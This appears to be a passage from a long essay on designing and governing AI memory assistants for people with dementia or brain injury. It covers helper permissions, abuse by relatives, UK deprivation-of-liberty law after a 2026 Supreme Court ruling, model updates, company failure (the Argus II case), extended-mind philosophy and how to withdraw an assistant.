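In W3C's draft, the user normally sets the level of support, which can range from advice alone to letting a helper view an account, receive notices of high-risk activity, or even cancel a decision. The user can also keep chosen topics private. For example, someone may want help with grocery shopping but prefer to buy cigarettes in private. If a helper blocks a purchase, the user can get a message asking whether they agree. Regular checks would confirm that the user still wants the help and that nobody is forcing it on them. W3C says that if a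 service cannot achieve this, it may be better not to offer supported decision-making.

These ideas need adapting for people with memory loss. A notice that a helper has blocked "your purchase" is little use to someone who has forgotten the purchase. Ruth would need a message like "Yesterday you asked for a £60 kettle, and your daughter stopped the order. Do you still want it?" The message should go directly to her in the morning, not to an email account that her daughter manages.

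A button on a screen is a weak check for coercion, because the person pressuring Ruth may be standing beside her when she presses it. Her friend could ask her instead, as with consent to the device itself. W3C also warns that constant requests for consent can burden the helper. A daughter who gets ten requests a day will probably start approving them without reading them.

### What people want from location tracking

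A relative and the person wearing a tracker may see it differently. Löbe and Petersen (2025), in *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, interviewed 12 people with dementia and 15 family caregivers in Germany. Almost all of those with dementia were at an early stage, and nine of the 12 spoke to the researchers alone. Participants discussed illustrated stories about three technologies. A GPS bracelet reports the wearer's location, either constantly or only when they leave a set area. A camera detects early signs of anger or distress and alerts the caregiver. The third technology helps people get dressed.

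Both groups liked the bracelet overall, mainly because it could let someone go shopping or take a walk without an escort. But many participants vehemently rejected permanent tracking. People with dementia generally valued privacy highly, and some were willing to accept less safety to keep it. Some caregivers were willing to give up the person's privacy to make them safer.

Concerns about the tracking bracelet went beyond freedom and control. Some people with dementia were afraid of accidents and preferred company to going out alone with a bracelet. Some caregivers thought it irresponsible to let them go out alone even with one, and some feared having to be constantly on call. Ruth could gain freedom but become lonelier if a tracker replaced her Sunday walk with her daughter.

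Mr Schwarz, who has dementia, imagined a man who kept going to a lake after his family had told him not to. His family would always know, and "he will certainly be reproached afterwards". Alerting family only when someone crosses a set boundary would keep Ruth's ordinary errands private, but it would not help this man, since his family would presumably put the lake outside the boundary. He needs an agreement about how his family will use the information. Ruth and her daughter could agree that her daughter will respond to an alert by checking that Ruth is safe, and will not bring up the outing later.

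Some bracelets can also direct the wearer home. Directions seem the best first step because they help Ruth without telling anyone where she is. If she is still lost after a time she has chosen, such as half an hour, the device could share her location with her daughter until she gets home. It could then delete the location data, since her daughter doesn't need a record of past walks.

Most participants disliked the camera, and many caregivers agreed with the people with dementia on this. Both groups defended the right to be angry or sad. Ms Schneider, a caregiver, compared stepping in at every first sign of emotion to putting a person on drugs. Ms Lehmann, whose husband has dementia, disagreed because a warning might spare them both an aggressive argument whose effects would last much longer than ten minutes. A memory assistant that guessed Ruth's mood from her voice and reported it to her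 daughter would raise the same objections, even if it never sent a recording.

The interviews are better evidence of people's reasons than of how common each view is. The sample was small, and most participants with dementia had never used the devices they were judging. Many did not want the devices yet but could imagine using them if their dementia got worse. This is a reason to ask them again later rather than treat an early "perhaps one day" as consent.

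### Ruth's permissions

Suppose Ruth is now 77. A paid carer comes every morning, and the assistant orders her groceries and can pay bills. Her permissions might look like this.

| Power | Her daughter | Dr Patel | The paid carer |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the record | Medical appointments and regular bills, for three months at a time | Whatever Ruth chooses to show him, during the appointment only | Today's meals, tablets and visits, during the shift only |
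| Receive alerts | If Ruth is out on a freezing night or still lost after half an hour, until Ruth changes this | None | If Ruth asks for help during the shift |
| Change settings | Volume and reminder times, with Ruth present, for three months at a time | None | None |
| Approve actions | May hold a payment of over £200 to someone new for one extra day, but not cancel it, for three months at a time | None | None |

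Nobody listed in the table can see her conversations with friends. Her friend from the lunch club, who acts as second supporter, receives a list that shows who has opened the record and when, but not what they read.

Dr Patel has the least access because he needs little of the record. He already has his own notes, and a surgery is not set up to watch for alerts at night. Ruth might also become less willing to talk near the device if he could look through the record at any time. When she wants him to know how often she has felt dizzy, she can ask the assistant to read out those entries in front of him.

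The carer's access ends with the shift, so a carer who leaves the agency doesn't keep it. Each carer should have their own login, because with a shared agency password the list of people who opened the record wouldn't show which carer did. The assistant may also record the carer at work. If Ruth's daughter wants to use the assistant to check on the carer, that is a separate purpose, and both Ruth and the carer need to know about it. Some caregivers Löbe and Petersen interviewed worried about technology that would monitor their work.

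The table leaves out much that a daughter might want to know, such as whether her mother has eaten or been crying. The daughter can still phone and ask, and Ruth can decide what to tell her.

### When a helper misuses access

W3C warns that websites must not assume that helpers are honest or that they put the user's needs first. Suppose the cousin who never repays Ruth offers to help with the assistant, and she gives him full access. He could delete the conversation in which he borrowed £300, and REMORA's thorough deletion, which protects Ruth when she uses it herself, would help him hide the loan. Helpers should therefore be unable to delete anything, and the assistant should treat their corrections like Ruth's own, keeping both the original and the correction and recording who gave each.

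Adding entries may be even more effective than removing them. The cousin could write a reminder, "You promised Alan the car", and Ruth would hear it in the voice she relies on to recall her past. Ms Schneider thought that a man with dementia would take a suggestion from a smart clothes hanger more readily than from his carer. That is useful when he is choosing a shirt, but it also means that a relative may be more persuasive through a device than in person. The assistant should always name the source, as in "Your cousin Alan asked me to tell you this."

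Relatives can read something private without meaning any harm. Ruth's daughter might open the wrong conversation, find out that her mother thinks she's bossy, and visit less often, and Ruth would not know why. Private topics therefore need a technical barrier as well as a promise not to look.

Spending is harder to judge. W3C gives the example of an elderly man who buys perfume for his aide. The purchase may be a sign of misuse or a birthday present, so one bottle is weak evidence. It would be more worrying if he bought presents only when the aide was in the room, or if the aide had recently gained the power to approve his purchases.

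Other signs are easier for an outsider to notice than for Ruth. Entries about money may keep changing soon after the same helper logs in. A relative may mention something Ruth told only her friend, or Ruth may start taking her calls in the hall again. The first step is to ask her. Meanwhile, suspending the helper's power to edit or approve is only a small inconvenience to an honest helper.

Ruth should be able to ask "Who has been looking at my record?" and hear a short answer, such as "Your daughter opened Wednesday's appointment at six o'clock. Nobody else has looked this week." No helper should be able to edit the access log or turn it off. The assistant also shouldn't tell helpers that she asked, since someone who is frightened of a relative may not dare to ask if the relative could find out.

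But a log protects Ruth only if someone acts on it, and she may forget by lunchtime what she heard at breakfast. A second supporter can check it every month for patterns. This person should preferably come from another part of her life, because two siblings may both have a financial interest in her house. Ruth should also have an outside contact with no access to the record, such as the council's adult safeguarding team, which looks into suspected abuse. The team's number should be on a card by the phone as well as in the assistant, because a helper might manage to remove it from the assistant.

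### People with no trusted relative

Some people have no family, and others have relatives they would not trust with even trivial information. If the set-up screen requires a "family contact", the first group cannot complete it, and the second may feel pressed to name someone they need protection from. The screen should let users answer "nobody".

The assistant can do more to protect the user without involving anyone else. It can delay an unusual payment until the morning, direct a lost user home, and keep the record closed to everyone but the user. It can pass real emergencies to a staffed alarm service, which needs an address and a way into the building but not a transcript.

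The user still needs a person who can notice that something is wrong. A paid advocate or a charity volunteer could hear the access log once a month and ask the user, in private, whether they still want the assistant. David, in Sinclair and colleagues' study, wanted such an independent third party. England provides independent advocates for some people who lack capacity and have nobody suitable to consult, but mainly for decisions such as serious medical treatment or a move into a care home. Choosing who can read a memory assistant's record would not normally qualify.

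A care provider is the easiest substitute to find, but often a poor one. W3C gives the fictional example of Fred, whose group home represents him in W3C's own work so that his name stays out of its publications. That may suit Fred, but a home that could see a resident's whole record could also read his complaints about the home. Professionals also change jobs, so W3C wants people to have a way to replace a supporter who leaves. The supporter's access should end on the day they leave, even if nobody has taken over.

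W3C advises withholding shared control when nobody can rule out coercion. That makes sense for the power to approve spending, but withholding the whole assistant for the same reason would deny help to the people who have the least help. They can still have a private assistant with no helper involved.

### When monitoring becomes a deprivation of liberty

Tracking Ruth on walks she is free to take raises a question of privacy under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 5, which protects physical liberty, becomes relevant only when monitoring helps to keep her in one place and the state bears some responsibility, for instance because a council arranged her care. She would then be entitled to legal safeguards, including a speedy court decision on whether the confinement is lawful. These rules concern people who lack the capacity to decide about their care and where they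 live, so nobody may confine Ruth for her own good while she can make those decisions herself.

From 2014, British courts applied the "acid test" from the case *Cheshire West*. A person who lacked the capacity to consent to their care arrangements was deprived of liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave, even if they seemed content. An assistant that watched Ruth all day and called a carer whenever she reached the front door could easily have helped to meet that test.

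The UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) overruled *Cheshire West* on 2 June. Courts must now consider the person's whole situation, and no single factor is decisive. The factors include the type, duration and effects of the restrictions, how carers apply them, whether the person objects and how normal the surroundings are. When the arrangements are far from confinement in a prison cell, their purpose matters too.

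The court also held that someone without legal capacity can validly consent to confinement, but only if they are aware enough of their living arrangements to know and communicate whether they are happy with them. If there is serious doubt, nobody may infer consent. The judgment, which Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* quotes, lists electronic monitoring among measures open to overuse, misuse or abuse, and confirms that a deprivation of liberty can happen in a domestic setting.

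In England, the Department of Health and Social Care's *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026) advises that restrictions would have to be greater at home than elsewhere to deprive someone of liberty. Any objection from the person suggests a deprivation, and trying to leave or pushing carers away can count as objecting. The local authority can authorise the arrangement in a hospital or care home. If the person is at home, the case goes to the Court of Protection, which deals with people who lack capacity.

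Suppose Ruth, who is 80, can no longer make decisions about her care. She comes and goes freely by day, and if she leaves at night, a door sensor alerts her daughter, who walks her home. This is probably not a deprivation of liberty. Suppose instead that the council provides round-the-clock carers, who turn her back whenever the assistant warns them that she is at the door, and she shouts to be let out. This probably is a deprivation of liberty, even though she is in her own home.

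If the assistant offers a woman tea each time she reaches for her coat, and she always sits down again, it is hard to tell whether she agrees to stay. She may be content, or she may have learned that asking to leave gets her nowhere. The Northern Ireland Department of Health's *What does deprivation of liberty mean following the UK Supreme Court judgment* (2026) warns that contentment is not the same as consent, and that fear, pressure from relationships or a habit of going along with others can undermine apparent agreement. An assistant that distracts her skilfully could hide objections that should prompt a legal review. Her carers should therefore record every time she heads for the door, even when she accepts the tea and sits down.

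Northern Ireland's authorisation scheme applies more broadly than the one in England and Wales, so cases about care in the community mostly do not need to go to court. People can challenge an authorisation before a tribunal, which does not publish its judgments. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI* (2026) describes the first reported court decision there since the ruling. It concerned a 13-year-old boy who was closely supervised, usually one-to-one, and had limited access to the kitchen. The judge found that these restrictions did not deprive him of his liberty, partly because he went to school and a youth club and seemed generally content. The judge also observed that, without a clear dividing line, judges will reach different decisions in very similar cases.

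The English cases vary too. *Considering ‘deprivation of liberty’ in a family home setting after AGNI* (Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection, 2026) is an observer's report of a case in which the judge found that a young woman was not deprived of her liberty, although she was under constant supervision and control in an annex to her family's home. Objections can change the result, as in *P’s objections to early evening curfew are “compelling” evidence* (Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection, 2026). Most of these decisions depend on their own facts and do not bind other courts, according to *Post- AGNI case tracker* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2026).

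Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports that three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". Their worry applies with some force to a quiet person under electronic monitoring, who may lose the automatic outside check that the acid test would have triggered. The law may also change again soon, because one of the fullest decisions so far, *Re AR (Whether restrictions amount to a deprivation of liberty)*, is going straight to the Court of Appeal, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy. That case concerned a person with round-the-clock one-to-one support, locked doors and window restrictors. Until the Court of Appeal rules, a family or care provider unsure about an arrangement like Ruth's should ask the council to look at it rather than rely on the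 person's silence.

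## Adjusting, replacing or withdrawing the aid

A memory assistant that suits its user now may not suit them in three years. Daniel may need it less, and Ruth may no longer be able to use it. The maker can also update the product, raise its price or go out of business.

### Fewer prompts for Daniel

In a method called fading, rehabilitation therapists begin with a prompt so clear that the person nearly always succeeds, then weaken it step by step. Daniel's assistant might start with "It's eight o'clock. Take the blue tablet from the kitchen drawer." Some weeks later it would ask only "Is there anything you do at eight?", and later still it would wait until quarter past and speak only if he had not logged the tablet. The steps need to be small because people with severe memory impairment tend to repeat their own mistakes. If a weak prompt leads Daniel to guess wrongly, he may remember the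 guess.

Suppose he moves to a weaker prompt once he has remembered on at least six days out of seven. If his real chance of remembering is only 60% a day, he will still pass in about 16% of weeks (0.6⁷ + 7 × 0.6⁶ × 0.4 ≈ 0.16). Requiring two good weeks in a row cuts this to about 2.5%, while someone who remembers 90% of the time would pass at the first attempt 72% of the time. The stricter rule makes sense for tablets, as does starting the fading with something harmless, such as putting the bins out.

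The benefits of NeuroPage often lasted after people stopped using the pager. When Jessica Fish and colleagues later compared participants by type of injury, they found that those with head injuries tended to keep their gains, while those who had had strokes tended to return to where they had started. Daniel will therefore learn more from a trial week without prompts than from the overall result.

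He may also prefer to keep the prompts. People with poor eyesight keep wearing glasses, and nobody calls that a failure of rehabilitation. But the choice should be his, made with a therapist if he has one, not with the company that sells the subscription.

### Fewer usable functions for Ruth

To ask the assistant a question, Ruth has to notice a gap in her memory, remember that the device might fill it, and put the question into words. She will probably lose this ability early. Reminders should stay useful for longer because she doesn't have to ask for them, but they work only while she can understand them and remember the instruction until she reaches the kitchen. Later still, she may get nothing from a spoken answer but enjoy a photograph or a song with someone beside her.

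Ruth may lose the ability to notice an absurd answer while she can still act on one. She would still trust the assistant and follow its answers, with nobody checking them. Her daughter should switch off answers about medicines and money before this happens, even if Ruth seems to be managing well.

Ruth is unlikely to notice these changes herself, and the usage log may not show what caused them. If her questions fall from ten a day to two, she may have forgotten the device, the microphone may be failing, or a new carer may be answering her questions. The log can also look normal when the assistant has stopped helping, because the software would count a reminder as acknowledged even if Ruth said "All right" and stayed in her chair. The paid carer who opens the pill box is better placed to notice than the company, which receives the same fee whether or not the assistant helps.

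### Whether reliance weakens memory

Families often worry that an aid will make a failing memory worse, and experiments with healthy people give this some support. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow and colleagues had people type trivia into a computer. Those who expected the computer to erase it remembered more than those who expected it to be saved. But Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone later found that saving one file before studying another improved memory for the second. People seem to put less effort into remembering what they can look up, which leaves more for other things. Neither experiment tested whether general ability to remember had declined.

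The evidence from people with impaired memories is limited and mixed. Hackett and colleagues' app seemed to replace a useful habit of checking, but Yiannis and colleagues' Alexa users reported using more memory strategies, and some people remembered better after using NeuroPage or SenseCam. None of these studies followed people with dementia for years. Even a long study would need a comparison group, because Ruth's memory will get worse whether or not she has an assistant.

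The evidence does not justify withholding an aid from Ruth so that she exercises her memory. Without it she would miss tablets and have frightening afternoons now, and nobody has shown that the exercise would help. The case for keeping her old skills in use alongside the aid is stronger. If she still writes the lunch club on her paper calendar, she can check it there when the assistant fails.

### Updates and lapsed subscriptions

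A company can replace the language model behind an assistant overnight, whereas a pager behaves the same way until it breaks. If the old and new models each answer 190 of 200 test questions correctly, the company can report that accuracy is unchanged, even though the new model may have corrected eight of the old mistakes and made eight new ones. Ruth may then get wrong answers to questions on which she had learned to trust the assistant. The company should compare the two models question by question, paying most attention to questions about medicines and appointments and to those that the old model correctly declined to answer.

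Replacing the model that produces embeddings, the lists of numbers used to search by meaning, can do less obvious damage. Numbers from two different models are not comparable, so the company has to recompute them for every stored entry. If it misses some, a search by meaning may no longer find those entries even though they still exist, and the assistant might tell Daniel it has no record of a conversation it described to him last week.

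Users should be able to postpone an update and go back to the old version if the new one confuses them. A small company may be unable to keep the old version running for long, because it often rents its language model from a larger company that retires old models. It can at least keep the same voice, screen layout and wording of common reminders, since someone with poor memory may never learn new ones.

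A subscription can lapse because a bank card expires or because Ruth mistakes the renewal notice for a scam. The assistant should then stop recording but keep giving existing medicine reminders and answering from the record for perhaps three months, while the company contacts Ruth and the person she has named. If the company cut her off the day she missed a payment, it would be using her dependence on the assistant to collect a debt.

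### The Second Sight precedent

The best-documented case of a company abandoning people who relied on its prosthesis is that of Second Sight Medical Products, an American company that made the Argus II implant for people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited eye disease. A camera on a pair of glasses captured the scene, and 60 electrodes on the retina let the wearer see simple shapes. According to *Brain-computer interface commercialization* (Powell and Zhou, 2026), the company had hoped to treat 2,000 people within five years of approval, but only about 350 received the implant in nearly a decade. Sales brought in about $32 million, compared with nearly $300 million in investment and grants.

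Second Sight began phasing out the Argus II in 2019 and in March 2020 announced that it was laying off more than 80 of its 108 employees. Users said the company never told them that upgrades had ended and that they found out second-hand, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*, which draws on an investigation by the magazine IEEE Spectrum. When one man's processing unit shattered in November 2020, he had to appeal to other people to find a refurbished one. Users had to choose between leaving an obsolete device in the eye, where it could interfere with MRI scans, and having a potentially risky operation to remove it.

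The company said it still had a few external parts and was giving doctors "virtual support". *Orphan medical devices* (Akodad, Haon and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless reports that support was not assured from 2020 to 2023, after which a limited service resumed under new ownership. The paper blames regulators as well as the company, because both Europe and the United States approved the implant without requiring anyone to maintain it. The European Union now requires companies to give six months' notice before withdrawing a medical device, but does not oblige them to keep supplying it. A memory assistant sold as an ordinary consumer product might not count as a medical device, in which case the notice rule would not apply either.

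Software is easier to stop using or replace than an implant, because it requires no surgery and a company can copy the record to another product in minutes. But an Argus II implant could keep working until a part broke, whereas an assistant that runs on a company's servers stops for every user on the day the company shuts the servers down. An assistant's failure can also be harder to recognise. Science Friday reported that Barbara Campbell was changing trains in the New York subway when her implant beeped and her artificial vision vanished. She knew at once what she had lost, but if Ruth's assistant loses a year of entries, Ruth may conclude that nothing happened that year.

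The philosopher Anders Sandberg points out that a promise of lifelong support is worth little if the company goes bankrupt. In *Your eyes will be discontinued*, he therefore proposes contracts that require technical information to be released if the provider fails, a legal right to repair, and open standards that let other people maintain a device. Akodad and colleagues suggest "exit-insurance" schemes to keep devices available after their makers leave the market. The company behind a memory assistant could store the record in a published format and set aside enough money to run its servers for six months. A buyer should ask about both before Ruth depends on the product.

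Even a short trial can create dependence. A developer quoted in *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants* saw the shock and loss a paralysed person felt when they had to give up an experimental exoskeleton after long, intensive training. Another respondent thought such cases were less clear-cut, because researchers repeatedly tell participants that they may not benefit. That warning gives less protection to someone who will not remember it. Researchers who test memory assistants at home should decide before the first visit who may keep the device and for how long.

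### Otto's notebook

Losing his assistant would make Daniel's life harder, and some philosophers think it could also destroy part of his mind. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) describes two imaginary people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything useful in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes there too.

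Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto did too, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. They hold that information counts as a belief because of its role in guiding action, and that it can play that role outside the skull. If Otto had mistakenly written "51st Street", he would have believed that the museum was there. By the same reasoning, if a software update changed the addresses in Daniel's assistant while he slept, it would change his beliefs.

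Clark and Chalmers count the information in Otto's notebook among his beliefs because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can get at it easily, automatically accepts what he finds, and consciously endorsed it at some time in the past. They are unsure whether the last condition is necessary, and they do not count everything a person could look up. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark later restated the first three conditions as reliability, accessibility and trust, and thought that searching Google on a phone would fail on trust.

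A memory assistant meets these conditions unevenly.

- **Reliability.** Daniel passes if he carries the assistant all day and consults it before saying "I don't know". Ruth's does not pass while she uses it only for medical appointments. Someone with anosognosia who never thinks to consult the device fails completely, however good it is.
- **Accessibility.** Short interruptions don't matter, since Inga cannot consult her memory when she is asleep. A battery that lasts an hour, or a search that often misses the right entry, is a more serious problem.
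- **Trust.** Daniel may accept an answer about where he parked as readily as a memory. But a careful designer will encourage him to check a dose against the label, and the more he checks, the less that part of the record resembles a belief.
- **Past endorsement.** Otto wrote each entry himself. An automatic recorder also keeps remarks that Daniel never noticed and inferences that he never made. His own dictated notes would pass.

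Clark and Chalmers's argument, if it works, applies to parts of some users' records but rarely to a whole product. It also implies that the user who accepts every answer without question comes closest to having an extended mind, yet a wrong answer will harm that user most.

### Objections to the argument

Critics often reply that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and forms a belief about the museum when he reads it. Clark answers that we could equally say Inga believes only that the address is in her memory. We don't, because the extra step explains nothing, and Otto uses his notebook as automatically as Inga uses her memory.

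In *The Narrow Mind*, Gertler accepts that Otto's notebook has the same status as Inga's stored beliefs but draws the opposite conclusion, that neither is part of the self in the deepest sense. She holds that only what is passing through a person's mind now is strictly mental. She imagines Otto sharing his notebook with a twin who also has Alzheimer's disease. If the notes were beliefs, the twins would share the same beliefs, and neither would have special access to his own mind. Married couples who share a memory assistant would raise the same problem.

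Another of Gertler's examples is closer to the worry about vendors. Elsa mistakes a demon for a virtuous creature and gives it permission to decide what she believes. The demon is always there, its messages need no decoding, she accepts them automatically, and she agreed to the arrangement. It seems to meet all four conditions, yet Elsa would surely say that something outside her was controlling her thoughts. A company that fed Ruth slanted answers would be in the demon's position. Calling this interference requires a reason to say that the company is not part of Ruth's mind, and the four conditions do not provide one.

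Carter and Palermos, in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, use a stricter test, which requires the person and the device to continuously affect each other. A phone number stored on a SIM card does not qualify, because the information flows only one way. They also reach a stronger conclusion, that deliberately damaging a device that qualifies is personal assault. They argue that such a device partly makes up the person's mental faculties, and that intentional harm to whatever underlies those faculties is personal assault. In their example, a hacker disables two people's laptops. One laptop is new, while the other's owner has spent two years arranging it around the way he thinks. On their view, only the second owner is a victim of assault.

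Carter and Palermos argue that damaging a device could still be assault even if the device can be replaced. A good artificial leg would also be replaceable, they say, and destroying a real leg would still be assault. They accept that a backup makes damage to today's hardware less serious, so they shift their concern to attacks on online accounts and backups. They add that the loss could be much worse for people with dementia or brain damage who use phones in place of memory. By their own test, though, Ruth has a weak claim if she only asks for a dose and hears it, because this is little more than looking up a phone number. Daniel has a better claim if he constantly dictates, corrects and reorganises his notes.

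In *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, Ruiz Rivera (2026) doubts that the word "assault" adds anything. Ruiz Rivera argues that it either only relabels the damage or wrongly assumes that the moral right against assault always protects people better than the right against property damage. Palermos has since developed the argument in a book, *Cyborg Rights*. In *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law*, Capriati (2026) objects that reading someone's stored data still seems less grave than reading their thoughts, even when the data are more useful. A climber caught on a mountain at night might rather lose the memory of the path than the phone that recorded it, but this shows only that the phone is useful.

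Ruiz Rivera's objection seems right about the law. A court could not easily decide whether Daniel trusted his assistant enough for it to count as part of his mind. Carter and Palermos claim only that their idea deserves serious consideration. Their argument also concerns intentional harm, so it would not have helped the users of the Argus II, whose supplier ran out of money.

### Stored memories and identity

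The philosopher Marya Schechtman holds that a person's identity is partly the story they can tell about their life, so dementia damages identity as it erodes the memories in that story. Photographs, letters and furniture can carry some of those memories. In one study, Mary, an 80-year-old with moderate dementia, made a book from her wedding album, an invitation and old telegrams. The book brought back many happy memories of her husband, who had died early in their marriage, and her sister was astonished at how much she had told the researchers. Some philosophers think such objects are part of a person's memory and conclude that others have a duty not to take them away. Daniel Dennett compared moving people with dementia out of their homes to brain surgery.

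This argument gives Ruth a stronger claim to her stories about Tom, which are part of her life story, than to the time of last month's dental appointment. It also makes a move into a care home a bad time to remove the assistant, because she will already have lost the kitchen, the dresser and the view that prompted her memories. The home may want to ban the assistant to protect other residents' privacy, but it could forbid recording in shared rooms and still let her play back her own stories in her bedroom.

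But a record holds thousands of fragments, and someone has to choose and connect them to make a life story. If software or a relative does all of this, the story may no longer be Ruth's own. She should help to make a short collection while she can still say which memories matter and why.

### Duties that do not depend on the philosophy

Someone who hides a stranger's wheelchair does a serious wrong, even if the wheelchair is only property, because they knowingly leave the stranger unable to do what they depend on it for. A company that invites people with memory loss to rely on its product can foresee the same kind of harm if it withdraws the product, and so can a relative who takes the device away as a punishment. Both owe the user warning, a copy of the record and time to arrange other help, whatever theory of the mind is correct. The company should also keep the record confidential during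 a sale or bankruptcy, when it may be one of the company's few remaining valuable assets.

Withdrawing an assistant is sometimes best for the user, even if the assistant is part of the user's mind, just as surgeons sometimes have good reason to remove part of the body. The extended-mind argument therefore doesn't rule out withdrawal, which limits its importance.

### How to withdraw an assistant

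If Ruth refuses to be recorded, recording stops that day. The slower procedure below is for replacing the help she has been getting when a company has announced a closure or the assistant no longer works for her. The time periods in it are suggestions.

| Time before the end | What happens | How to tell that it has worked |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | The company writes to Ruth and her supporters on paper. Her daughter explains it, puts a card by the device and explains it again each month | Someone other than the company can say what will stop and when |
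| Five months | The company supplies the whole record, with dates, speakers, original words and corrections | Her daughter opens it on another computer and finds three known conversations |
| Four months | Ruth and her daughter list every job the assistant does and name a person or simpler aid for each | No job has "family" beside it instead of a name |
| Three months | Ruth goes a week without the assistant, which stays in a drawer. A carer gives her the tablets | They compare completed tasks and distress with an ordinary week |
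| Two months | The new helpers take over one job at a time | Each job has gone well for two weeks |
| The last day | The company stops the service, confirms the export and deletes its copy | Her daughter has the confirmation in writing |

A full export is necessary, but by itself it would be nearly useless to Ruth, because five years of use at ten entries a day would produce more than 18,000 entries. She needs the collection of stories and two printed pages listing her medicines, appointments, telephone numbers and visitors. Daniel may prefer a searchable file that he can load into another assistant. Both should have the printed pages before any closure is announced, since a bankrupt company may give no notice.

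If Ruth misses appointments during the week without the assistant but is otherwise content, a phone call each morning may be enough. If she is frightened or wanders, her daughter should end the test early and look for a substitute more like the assistant. Daniel could extend his test to a month, because he may do badly at first and then adapt.

Families easily underestimate how much time human help takes. If Ruth asks ten questions a day and each takes three minutes on the telephone, someone has to find three and a half hours a week. A daughter with a job may not manage that, and an agency needs to know before the device is removed. Someone should also visit a month after the removal, because Ruth may not connect her new difficulties with a device she has forgotten.

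### The record after death

When Ruth dies, her executor can close the account, but this doesn't settle who may listen to five years of her conversations. Data protection law in the United Kingdom and the European Union generally protects only the living, though some member states have added rules for the dead. Ruth's death would remove most of that protection from her entries, but not from a living friend's remark about her own divorce. Ruth's daughter, who had permission to see medical appointments, should therefore not gain access to everything.

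Ideally, Ruth should decide this while she can. She might leave the stories about Tom to her daughter, give nobody the conversations with her friends, and ask for the rest to be deleted. The company should seal the record for about six months before deleting it, because the executor may need a particular entry, such as the cousin's promise to repay £300 or a doctor's instruction that someone has complained about. An independent person could look for that entry without opening the rest. If Ruth left no instructions, the safest default is to delete the record after the same period, since she agreed to use it as a memory aid, not to leave it to her family as an archive.

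Someone could also use Ruth's recordings to train a program to talk as she did. A grieving daughter might want one, and a company might offer it at a vulnerable moment. Ruth's consent to recording doesn't cover this, so nobody should make such a program unless she explicitly asked for it while she understood what it meant.
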